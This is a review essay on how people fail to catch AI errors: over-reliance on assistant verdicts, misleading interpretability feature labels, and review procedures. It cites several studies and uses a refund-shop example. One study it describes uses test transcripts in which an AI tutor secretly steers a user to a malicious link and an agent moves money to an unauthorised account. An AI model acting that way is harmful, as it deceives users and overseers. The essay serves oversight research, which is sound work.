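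Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite these habits in arguing that using AI systems erodes people's ability to oversee them. The original interviews can't establish this, because Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke to each developer only once and did not measure how many errors anyone missed. They describe the habits as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone could read. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers also gave agents mostly small tasks, and a plan has more chances to differ from the work when the task is long.

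A plan resembles the rules in the psychology experiments because it describes what should generally happen and leaves out unusual cases. The developers who relied on plans may have overgeneralized from them, or they may have known the risk and lacked the time to read the code. The interviews don't show which explanation is correct.

The refund shop could have this problem if it asked a coding agent to write a program that applies its policy. The agent might plan to take the purchase date from the receipt, count the days until the request and refuse if there are more than thirty. A developer would be right to approve this plan. The agent might then write code that reads the month first, and reads the day first only when the date would otherwise be impossible. A test with a receipt dated "20/11" would pass, because there is no twentieth month. But the code would read "3/11" as March 11 instead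 of November 3, and neither the plan nor the passed test would give the developer any reason to check a date like that.

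## Rating answers with help from an AI assistant

A reviewer who has too much to check can ask a second AI system for help. This assistant might look up facts, suggest an answer or give its own verdict, and the reviewer then has to notice when the assistant is wrong. Several experiments have compared these kinds of help. Participants read what an AI system had produced and mostly did not have to explain anything themselves. Between 20% and 62% of the AI answers they saw were wrong, so the experiments did not test how people handle rare failures.

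### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024 were accurate. They treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

Their assistant, also built on Gemini, broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the assistant's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 31 of 50 usable runs ended in "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 62% confidence.

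Over the whole set, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual participants were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers picked out the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, to find cases where people might still help. The assistant was right about only 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of several unaided participants was right about 71.3%.

Choosing cases by confidence leaves many errors unchecked. These figures imply that the assistant made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences. The other 125 or so were among the sentences on which it was more confident, which nobody would check under this scheme. The kettle refusal could go unchecked in the same way. A model that always reads the month first would misread "3/11" in nearly every run, so it would refuse the refund with high confidence and the case would never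 reach a reviewer.

Jain and colleagues then compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant, although its members could search online. The others saw different parts of the assistant's output. Here are the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences:

| What people saw | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong | Correct overall | Approximate d′ |
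|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the share of sentences that the assistant got right.)

In this table, the error to catch is a wrong verdict from the assistant, so the hit rate is people's accuracy when the assistant was wrong, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus their accuracy when it was right.

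People who saw the verdict with its reasoning had about the same d′ as people who worked alone, so seeing them doesn't seem to have made people worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. It did make them readier to agree with verdicts, whether they were right or wrong. Verdicts that looked right had a similar effect on people looking for errors in chains of thought. The search results and quotations, by contrast, helped people when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them.

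Showing the verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance (p = .042). When the assistant was wrong, people who saw only the verdict, or the reasoning without a verdict, did worse than unaided people, but not significantly so. The smallest of these p-values was just above .05, so these results don't show that a bare verdict is safe. Neither search results without the selected quotations nor a pair of opposing arguments made a clear difference either way.

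The benefit of quotations disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided participants from the same pool judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, up from 67.3%, and quotations no longer improved accuracy. Showing everything, including the confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004). A reviewer who does the same job every day is probably more like these practised participants.

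### Two suggested answers, or smaller questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested two other kinds of help on a wider range of questions, including science problems, logic puzzles, questions about long texts, and transcripts in which an AI system might be deceiving someone. The assistant was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On the main test set, it was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority vote of unaided people. Using people's answers where the model seemed less reliable raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

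The researchers tried both kinds of help on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. The model answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the model split each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered each one and flagged low-confidence answers for human input. It then combined its answers and the human input into a final answer.

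| Kind of help | Correct when the model was right (46 questions) | Correct when the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The suggested answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right (p = .006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance (p = .21). Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of over-reliance, and participants did adopt a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But they were no less accurate on those questions than people working alone, many of whom also got them wrong. By a rough calculation, the two gains differ by about 1.7 standard errors, so it is uncertain whether the suggestions helped more when the model was right.

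The subtasks showed no such asymmetry, but they didn't help overall either. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of asymmetry to participants not seeing the model's answers, but they describe a screen that showed the model's proposed answer next to each subtask. This method is also hard to compare with the others, because the model wrote the final answer and could lose people's contributions.

Splitting the question led to a wrong final answer on all 17 deception transcripts. The majority vote of people working alone was right on 9 of them, and with two suggested answers it was right on 13. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The model split the question into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent moved money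 to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and requested no human input on any of them.

The subtasks covered what usually matters in a conversation about gardening or a payment, but they left out the unusual thing that mattered in these cases, much as a summary might leave out the misread date. Because people were never asked about the exceptions, these failures don't show a bias in how people judge them.

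Choosing cases by the model's confidence would not have solved the problem, because on a larger set of 306 deception transcripts, confidence did not predict whether the model was right. A randomly chosen correct answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time.

### Researching an answer after seeing it

Quotations without a verdict may work because people read the evidence before they settle on an answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite situation, in which people know the model's answer before they investigate it. The paper is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check.

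In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for three of the four. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers.

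After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly worse than the model's 75%. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but in an unplanned comparison, participants who had read them did better when the model's direct answer was wrong (p < .001). The model also sometimes changed its answer in conversation. In 20 of the 72 cases where participants ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong, it had supported the correct answer while talking to them.

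Participants in the second study had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar topics. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up.

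The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given 75%. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggestions on the lists were likely to be useful. A separate group of ten people who did their research without seeing any AI answers also got 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study. That group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, so its results can't show that seeing the answers did harm.

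After their research, participants in the main study were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This was still true in a later wave of the study, in which participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. For example, someone checking a legal answer might confirm that it quotes a statute correctly, and then trust the answer more even though the statute doesn't apply.

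Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't rule out another one. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the easiest sources to find may also have pointed to the wrong answer. People might then have become more confident in the same mistake even without seeing the model's answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to research the questions either before or after seeing the answer.

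Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On the study's factual questions, participants did worse when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. This suggests that much of the benefit came from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. Either way, the study is weak evidence that people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

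### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Explanations can improve accuracy without helping anyone find errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the best team. In that situation, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

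Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) show in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that some explanations help people reject wrong answers. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

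They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. Among 340 participants, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, perhaps because people could solve those without much help.

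Other experiments in the series, which had 731 participants in total, support the same account. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow. A highlighted line is easier to check than a long list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) goes further and argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify an answer. On this view, explanations usually disappoint because most tasks have no check as easy as seeing that a wrong path through a maze crosses a wall. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that people may accept a language model's output when checking it would take more time and attention than they have.

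The newer experiments only partly fit this account. Xu and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that suggestions tended to help when they were easy to check, for example by pointing people to the right part of a long text. But in the fact-checking study, every kind of help slowed people down, especially search results and quotations. If quotations made checking easier, they did so by making good evidence easier to find, not by saving time.

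Paying for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking study either. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them. This may be because extra effort can always help a person find the wall in a maze but may not reveal what is wrong with a plausible argument about a fact.

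In the refund shop, the explanation "refused because the request falls outside the thirty-day limit" takes effort to check, because the reviewer still has to find the receipt and count the days. A display that put the model's reading, "11 March", next to a picture of the "3/11" on the receipt would be much easier to check. This would work for the kettle because the model misread the date, but it would not help if the model had read the date correctly and applied the wrong policy.

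### Deferring to a verdict or applying a rule

None of these experiments shows that people overgeneralize from a rule. In the fact-checking study, a participant might have judged a sentence about algae and then one about strawberries, and nothing they learned from the first would lead them to misjudge the second. If "the assistant is usually right" counted as a rule and its mistakes as exceptions, all over-reliance would be overgeneralization, and overgeneralization would no longer explain why people miss some errors more than others.

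A rater who defers to the assistant accepts its verdict without forming a separate view of the case, whereas a rater who applies a rule uses it to form a view. Researchers could distinguish the two with an experiment that includes equally wrong verdicts on typical and atypical cases.

Suppose the refund shop allows thirty days for unwanted goods but a year for faulty ones. Reviewers can look up the full policy, but nearly all the requests they see are for unwanted goods, and the model's rationales keep mentioning the thirty-day limit. Two imaginary reviewers would respond differently to the following decisions:

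| Request | Model's decision | Reviewer who always defers | Reviewer who always applies the thirty-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted lamp, after 12 days | Approves (right) | Agrees | Agrees |
| Unwanted lamp, after 12 days | Refuses (wrong) | Misses the error | Catches the error |
| Faulty toaster, after 40 days | Approves (right) | Agrees | Raises a false alarm |
| Faulty toaster, after 40 days | Refuses (wrong) | Misses the error | Misses the error |

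Both reviewers miss the refused toaster, so an experiment that planted errors only among exceptions couldn't distinguish them. It would need to include cases they judge differently, such as the refused lamp and the approved toaster. If real reviewers miss refused lamps about as often as refused toasters, deference is enough to explain the misses. If they catch most refused lamps, miss most refused toasters and object when the model correctly approves a toaster, they are probably applying the rule.

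Exceptions might also be harder for everyone to judge, so the researchers would need a group that saw the requests and decisions without rationales, and lamps and toasters whose errors this group caught equally often. They could then test whether adding rationales made people miss more errors on toasters than on lamps. Asking some reviewers to explain each decision before judging it would also show whether producing an explanation has a different effect from reading one.

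The errors could be fairly rare. Suppose each reviewer sees 200 decisions, of which two are wrongly refused lamps and two are wrongly refused toasters. With 200 reviewers who see rationales and 200 who don't, each group has 400 chances to catch each kind of error. If people catch around half of the errors and rationales create a gap of 15 percentage points in catch rates between lamps and toasters, the effect would be about three standard errors, or somewhat less because each reviewer judges several errors.

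## Short descriptions of what a model's internal parts do

An interpretability summary covers many cases, whereas rationales, chains of thought and an assistant's verdicts each concern a particular case. A developer at the refund shop might read that one internal unit "responds to expired deadlines" and then watch that unit to see when the model treats a request as late. The summary is a rule about the unit, and its exceptions are the texts on which the unit behaves differently. Researchers have tested many of these summaries for accuracy but have hardly studied the people who read them.

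### Neurons, features and labels

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which many layers then change. A neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes, and it activates when its value is positive, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. One neuron often activates on unrelated things, because the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several neurons.

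A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle this mixture. It learns a large set of "features" and rebuilds the model's numbers by combining only a few of them at a time. For example, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that sorts news articles and represents each token with 768 numbers. Their autoencoder had 6,144 features but could use only eight for any one token. Other autoencoders have no fixed limit and learn by making this quantity as small as possible:

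‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is the model's list of numbers, x̂ is the rebuilt list and f holds the strength of each feature. The squared distance grows when x̂ is a poor match for x, ‖f‖₁ grows when many features are active, and λ sets the balance between them. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, no term in the formula favors features that people can understand. Someone has to work out afterwards what each feature does.

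The usual way to label a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most, ask a person or a language model what they have in common, and test the answer on other texts. According to Feldhus and Kopf, Bills and colleagues did this in 2023 for all 307,200 neurons of the model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote the labels, and a model then used each label to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to other text. Only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used simpler tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked a model whether a text activates the feature, or whether the right words in it are highlighted.

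Asking a labelling model what a set of texts has in common is much like asking people why a vehicle is a Dax. The research group EleutherAI has published instructions that tell the labelling model to look for patterns and describe the general features the texts share. The labelling model therefore produces the explanation, and a reviewer reads it later. However, the labelling model can overlook an exception only if that exception is among the texts it receives.

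### Ten random examples and ten top examples

Suppose that 5% of the texts that activate a feature don't fit its label. If a labeller sees ten of these texts, picked at random, the chance that at least one is a misfit is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If 5% of texts didn't fit a description, a labeller would need to read 59 random texts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that didn't fit. If only 1% didn't fit, the labeller would need to read 299.

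The refund model's unit might respond strongly to phrases such as "past the return date" and weakly to dates such as "3/11". If all the misfits activate it weakly, the ten texts that activate it most strongly will include none of them, however many texts the labeller collects. "Responds to expired deadlines" would then fairly describe everything the labeller saw.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a better sampling method. It groups texts by how strongly they activate the feature, takes some from each group and adds some that don't activate it at all. This only partly solves the problem. For example, if the misfits all fall in the weakest fifth of the activations, they make up a quarter of that fifth. A labeller who sees two texts from each fifth then has a 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44% chance of seeing a misfit. That is far better than zero, but only slightly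 better than the chance with ten random texts.

### Neurons that seemed to change their meaning

A sample can also mislead because all its texts come from the same source. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early language model from Google. They ran BERT on sentences from four collections: Quora questions, question-answering texts, Wikipedia articles and books. For each neuron they studied, annotators read the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most and noted any pattern the sentences shared.

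A neuron often seemed to encode a single, simple concept within one collection but something else in another. (As an invented example, a neuron might pick out questions about money on Quora but descriptions of battles on Wikipedia.) The annotators found an average of about 2.5 patterns per neuron. A researcher who used only one collection would have seen one tidy pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

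The same thing happened with combinations of neurons, including random ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. Each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers. So the ten sentences that score highest on almost any combination are likely to resemble each other. Annotators may also have seen patterns in sentences that had nothing in common.

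BERT is an old, small model, but a newer result raises a similar doubt about sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts kept random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones 0.90. A feature's label can therefore be readable and pass the usual test without being a good guide to how the model works.

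In the BERT study, people produced the descriptions themselves, as participants did in the vehicle experiment. But the sentences that broke a pattern were mostly in the other collections, so the annotators weren't ignoring them. Their task also didn't include finding a model's failures.

### Labels that are too broad

Many labels cover far more than the feature responds to. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, described it as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The feature did not activate at all on a sentence about an HTML template, though the sentence fits the label well. A sentence about code libraries for Dart, a programming language, produced an activation of 135.54, well above the highest value on Neuronpedia (80.59).

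In another example, GPT-5 labelled a feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s". The feature did not respond to "The analyst checks the figures twice", but it did respond strongly to film titles containing "Hates". So even a more capable labelling model can write a label that is too broad. The researchers chose these two cases to illustrate the problem, but their wider tests suggest it is common. Across six combinations of model and layer, they measured how reliably text written to fit a label activated the feature. Neuronpedia's standard labels scored between 16% and 38%.

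Short labels can also hide differences between features. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to storytelling. Three features in Gemma-2-2B had almost the same label, about punctuation at the ends of sentences, but one was most closely associated with how prominent the characters were, another with the order of events and the third with the setting.

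### Precision and recall

There are two ways for a label to be wrong, and looking at a feature's activations reveals only one of them. Precision is the share of the texts activating the feature that fit the label. Recall is the share of the texts fitting the label that activate the feature. Here are some invented figures for the "expired deadlines" unit:

| | Text fits the label | Text doesn't fit | Total |
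|---|---|---|---|
| Unit activates | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Unit doesn't activate | 3,800 | 95,200 | 99,000 |
| Total | 4,750 | 95,250 | 100,000 |

The precision is 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95%, but the recall is only 950 ÷ 4,750 = 20%. A person who reads the activating texts will find that nearly all of them are about expired deadlines and may conclude that the label is very good. But the unit fails to activate on four out of five texts about expired deadlines, so a developer who assumes that an inactive unit means the model isn't treating a request as late will often be wrong. The web-development label probably had the same fault, since text about Dart arguably fits it but most text about programming doesn't activate the feature.

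*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) reports a measure close to recall. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer.

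The new texts might have been poor imitations. To check this, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the activating ones. They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating texts, so poor imitation can explain only a little of the result.

Most features in this study did well, which suggests that features are often more consistent than their labels. Tian and colleagues left the labels out of the instructions to GPT-4.1-mini because including them had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which they attributed to the labels being too general. But they excluded every feature that activated on fewer than 15 texts in a sample of two million tokens, so the results don't cover features that respond to rare things, and those features may matter most to someone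 looking for rare failures.

### Trying to prove a label wrong

A test can fail to expose an overly broad label if the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random. For example, "contractions ending in n't" is too broad a label for a feature that responds only to "can't", but it will easily pass a test that uses random web pages, because a random sentence probably contains no such contraction. A sentence with "won't" is a harder test because it fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore searched for near misses, sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. These sentences were better at exposing wrong labels and revealed biases in existing labelling methods. The paper also proposed a method that revises a label repeatedly, and labels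 with several parts for features that respond to more than one thing.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process built from language models. One model reads the top ten examples and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, the system writes a text that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text. In the contraction example, which comes from this study, Neuronpedia had labelled a feature of the model Qwen3-4B as responding to contractions with "n't". Test sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, so the system narrowed the label to "can't".

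The revised labels were much better than Neuronpedia's for writing new text that activates the feature, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.12 in a late layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They were only slightly better for predicting how the feature would respond to existing text, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.52 in the same layer, with smaller differences in most others. The study covered ten features in each of 12 layers.

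These scores may differ because a narrow label makes it easy to write text that activates the feature but can leave out weaker triggers. The method He and colleagues use to train a model to write labels has a similar problem. It scores a label by the strongest activation that any of its test texts produces, so a label that names one powerful trigger can get the highest score even if the feature has several others. This method raised the range from 16–38% for Neuronpedia's standard labels to 27–58%, but it could replace labels that are too broad with labels that miss exceptions.

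In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to disprove a more ambitious label, "reasoning features", which other researchers had given to some features because they activate more on worked solutions than on ordinary text. For each feature, Ma, Liang and colleagues inserted a few words that strongly activated it, such as "wait" or "let", into text that contained no reasoning. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this alone increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

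The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had passed this test. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the feature, such as a complaint, beginning with "Okay", about a noisy coffee machine. It also rephrased reasoning so that the feature barely activated. By the researchers' criteria, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature.

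This test was very strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and almost any label might fail if a capable model searched that hard. The study shows that these labels have exceptions, but not how common they are in ordinary text. A label that is wrong about one text in 10,000 may be good enough for many purposes, but perhaps not for a reviewer looking for that text.

### Written descriptions of a model's internal state

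In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's state at one point in a text without using a fixed set of features. One copy of the model turns the state's numbers into a few English phrases, and another tries to rebuild the numbers from those phrases. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding. According to Šekrst and Geld, the rebuilt numbers capture about 60% to 80% of the variation between states in recent Claude models.

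Šekrst and Geld object that a false description can earn this reward, because a description only has to identify the state. Suppose the refund model is in a certain state whenever it reads a date in March, and most requests with a March date happen to be late. The phrase "the request is late" might be enough to rebuild the state, even though the state has nothing to do with lateness.

Anthropic's own tests are a partial answer to this objection. In one, the description of a model writing a couplet mentioned an intention to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt the model's internal state from each version of the description, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the two states. The model ended the line on "mouse" about half the time, so that part of the description was related to what the model did next. Šekrst and Geld accept that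 such tests show a causal connection, but don't think it follows that the state is an intention or a belief.

Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring themes and puts less weight on single claims, because those can be made up. This is sensible, but it favours rules over exceptions. If a description mentions March once in forty refusals, a reader who does this would probably dismiss it. The descriptions have still helped researchers trace a strange failure, in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes responded to English speakers in another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating these users as Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers.

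### Averages that hide opposite effects

Numerical summaries can hide exceptions as easily as verbal ones. Researchers often test what a direction in a model's internal numbers does by steering, or pushing the numbers along that direction and watching how the output changes. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes steering a model towards answers that support gun rights. On average, the effect grew smoothly as the steering got stronger. But responses to individual questions varied widely, and on a substantial share of them steering pushed the model away from those answers.

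For example, if steering raises the chance of the intended answer by 10 percentage points on 80 questions and lowers it by 10 points on the other 20, the average rises by (80 × 10 − 20 × 10) ÷ 100 = 6 points. If steering twice as hard doubled every change, the average would rise by 12 points. A graph of the average would climb steadily even though the intended answer was becoming less likely on a fifth of the questions. Similarly, a developer might steer the refund model towards leniency, see approvals rise overall and not notice that it now refuses more requests with ambiguous dates.

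The note also describes a feature that seemed important when a model had to work out who received something. In "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The feature's average effect across all the test sentences made it look relevant to the whole task, but it was active only when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary went to the store".

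Reporting the variance along with the average, as the note suggests, would help by showing that inputs respond differently, but it wouldn't show which inputs respond badly or why. The author also warns that trying explanations until one fits could produce a false pattern.

The score for how well an autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal numbers can be misleading in a similar way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that nearly 99.9% of the variation in one middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B lies along a single direction. The paper's autoencoder captured that direction almost perfectly but missed 33% of the remaining variation. Because the remainder is only about 0.11% of the total, this added only about 0.04% to the overall error, and the autoencoder scored 99.96%. Similarly, a reviewer who approves everything gets a high accuracy score when very few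 items should be rejected.

### The missing experiments on reviewers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading feature labels, or other short descriptions of a model's internals, makes reviewers better or worse at catching the model's failures. Human participants in this research have mostly judged the descriptions themselves, as in the studies Feldhus and Kopf list, where people rated whether descriptions were correct, readable or plausible. The research on labels therefore shows how sampling and summarizing can leave out exceptions, but not whether reviewers would overlook exceptions that were in front of them.

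The closest study is a small trial by Kerrigan and colleagues. Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability spent 30 minutes exploring the model that sorts news articles. For each feature, their tool showed snippets of text that activate it and how often the model is wrong on the articles those snippets come from. The students read these summaries and then formed their own ideas about the model. The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers did not count how many errors the students found or missed.

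The students liked the tool, but they often wanted to read the whole article instead of a snippet. When a feature had a high error rate, the snippets sometimes made the model's apparent mistakes look reasonable, and without the full text the students couldn't tell whether the model or the answer marked correct was wrong. The snippets could also leave out the text that had activated the feature. If a user copied a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature might respond differently because the surrounding words were missing.

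## Review procedures meant to catch exceptions

The students who tried out the news-sorting model wanted to read whole articles before deciding whether it had made a mistake. A review procedure can require this. It can also change the order in which reviewers see things, tell them what to look for, or include planted errors. In most experiments on such procedures, people read an AI system's answer or explanation instead of producing their own, and the errors were common. The research on rare targets studied people searching images without any explanations.

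### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts people as they make a decision so that they have to think about it. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, showing how similar each would taste and how much it would reduce the carbohydrates. On a quarter of the questions, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing something else. The kettle mistake was similar, because the model applied the right rule to a misread receipt.

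There were three forcing designs. Some participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The table combines the three designs, which did not differ significantly from each other:

| What people saw | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Found the right ingredient, all questions |
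|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people without an AI. Users also rated these designs as more complex.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that on questions the AI got right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. This 5-point loss may be chance, but it matters when the AI rarely fails. If the AI were wrong on 10 of 1,000 questions and the effects stayed the same, forcing would lead people to get about two more of those 10 questions right and about 50 more of the other 990 wrong. A reviewer who can recheck every disagreement might accept that tradeoff.

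People may also abandon a good first judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people judge three defendants from witness statements. A simulated AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, without giving reasons, and its rating contradicted the witnesses in the third case. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. But when the people who had judged first saw the rating and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right. This was not significantly different from the 34% who were right at the same step among people who saw the rating first.

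When the AI was right, judging first made people less accurate. Only 35% of those who judged first were right about both of the other defendants, compared with 63% of those who had seen the AI's ratings. So neither order is always better. But the results suggest that a review procedure should record the first judgement and pass disagreements to someone else, instead of asking the same person to reconsider. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, people who estimated first corrected the model equally well whether or not they could see its coefficients.

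Forcing procedures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three such procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Forcing procedures also take time, since a 30-second wait for each output adds more than eight hours to a review of 1,000.

### Looking for assumptions and counterexamples

A procedure can give reviewers a question to answer instead of making them wait. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people. Participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both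 and some did neither.

In the refund shop, the assumption question might be what "count the days since purchase" takes for granted. One answer is that the model has the right purchase date, which would lead a reviewer to the receipt. Asking the other kind of question, such as what would happen if the limit were sixty days, wouldn't lead the reviewer there.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly (p = .008), but neither differed significantly from people who were given no questions. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

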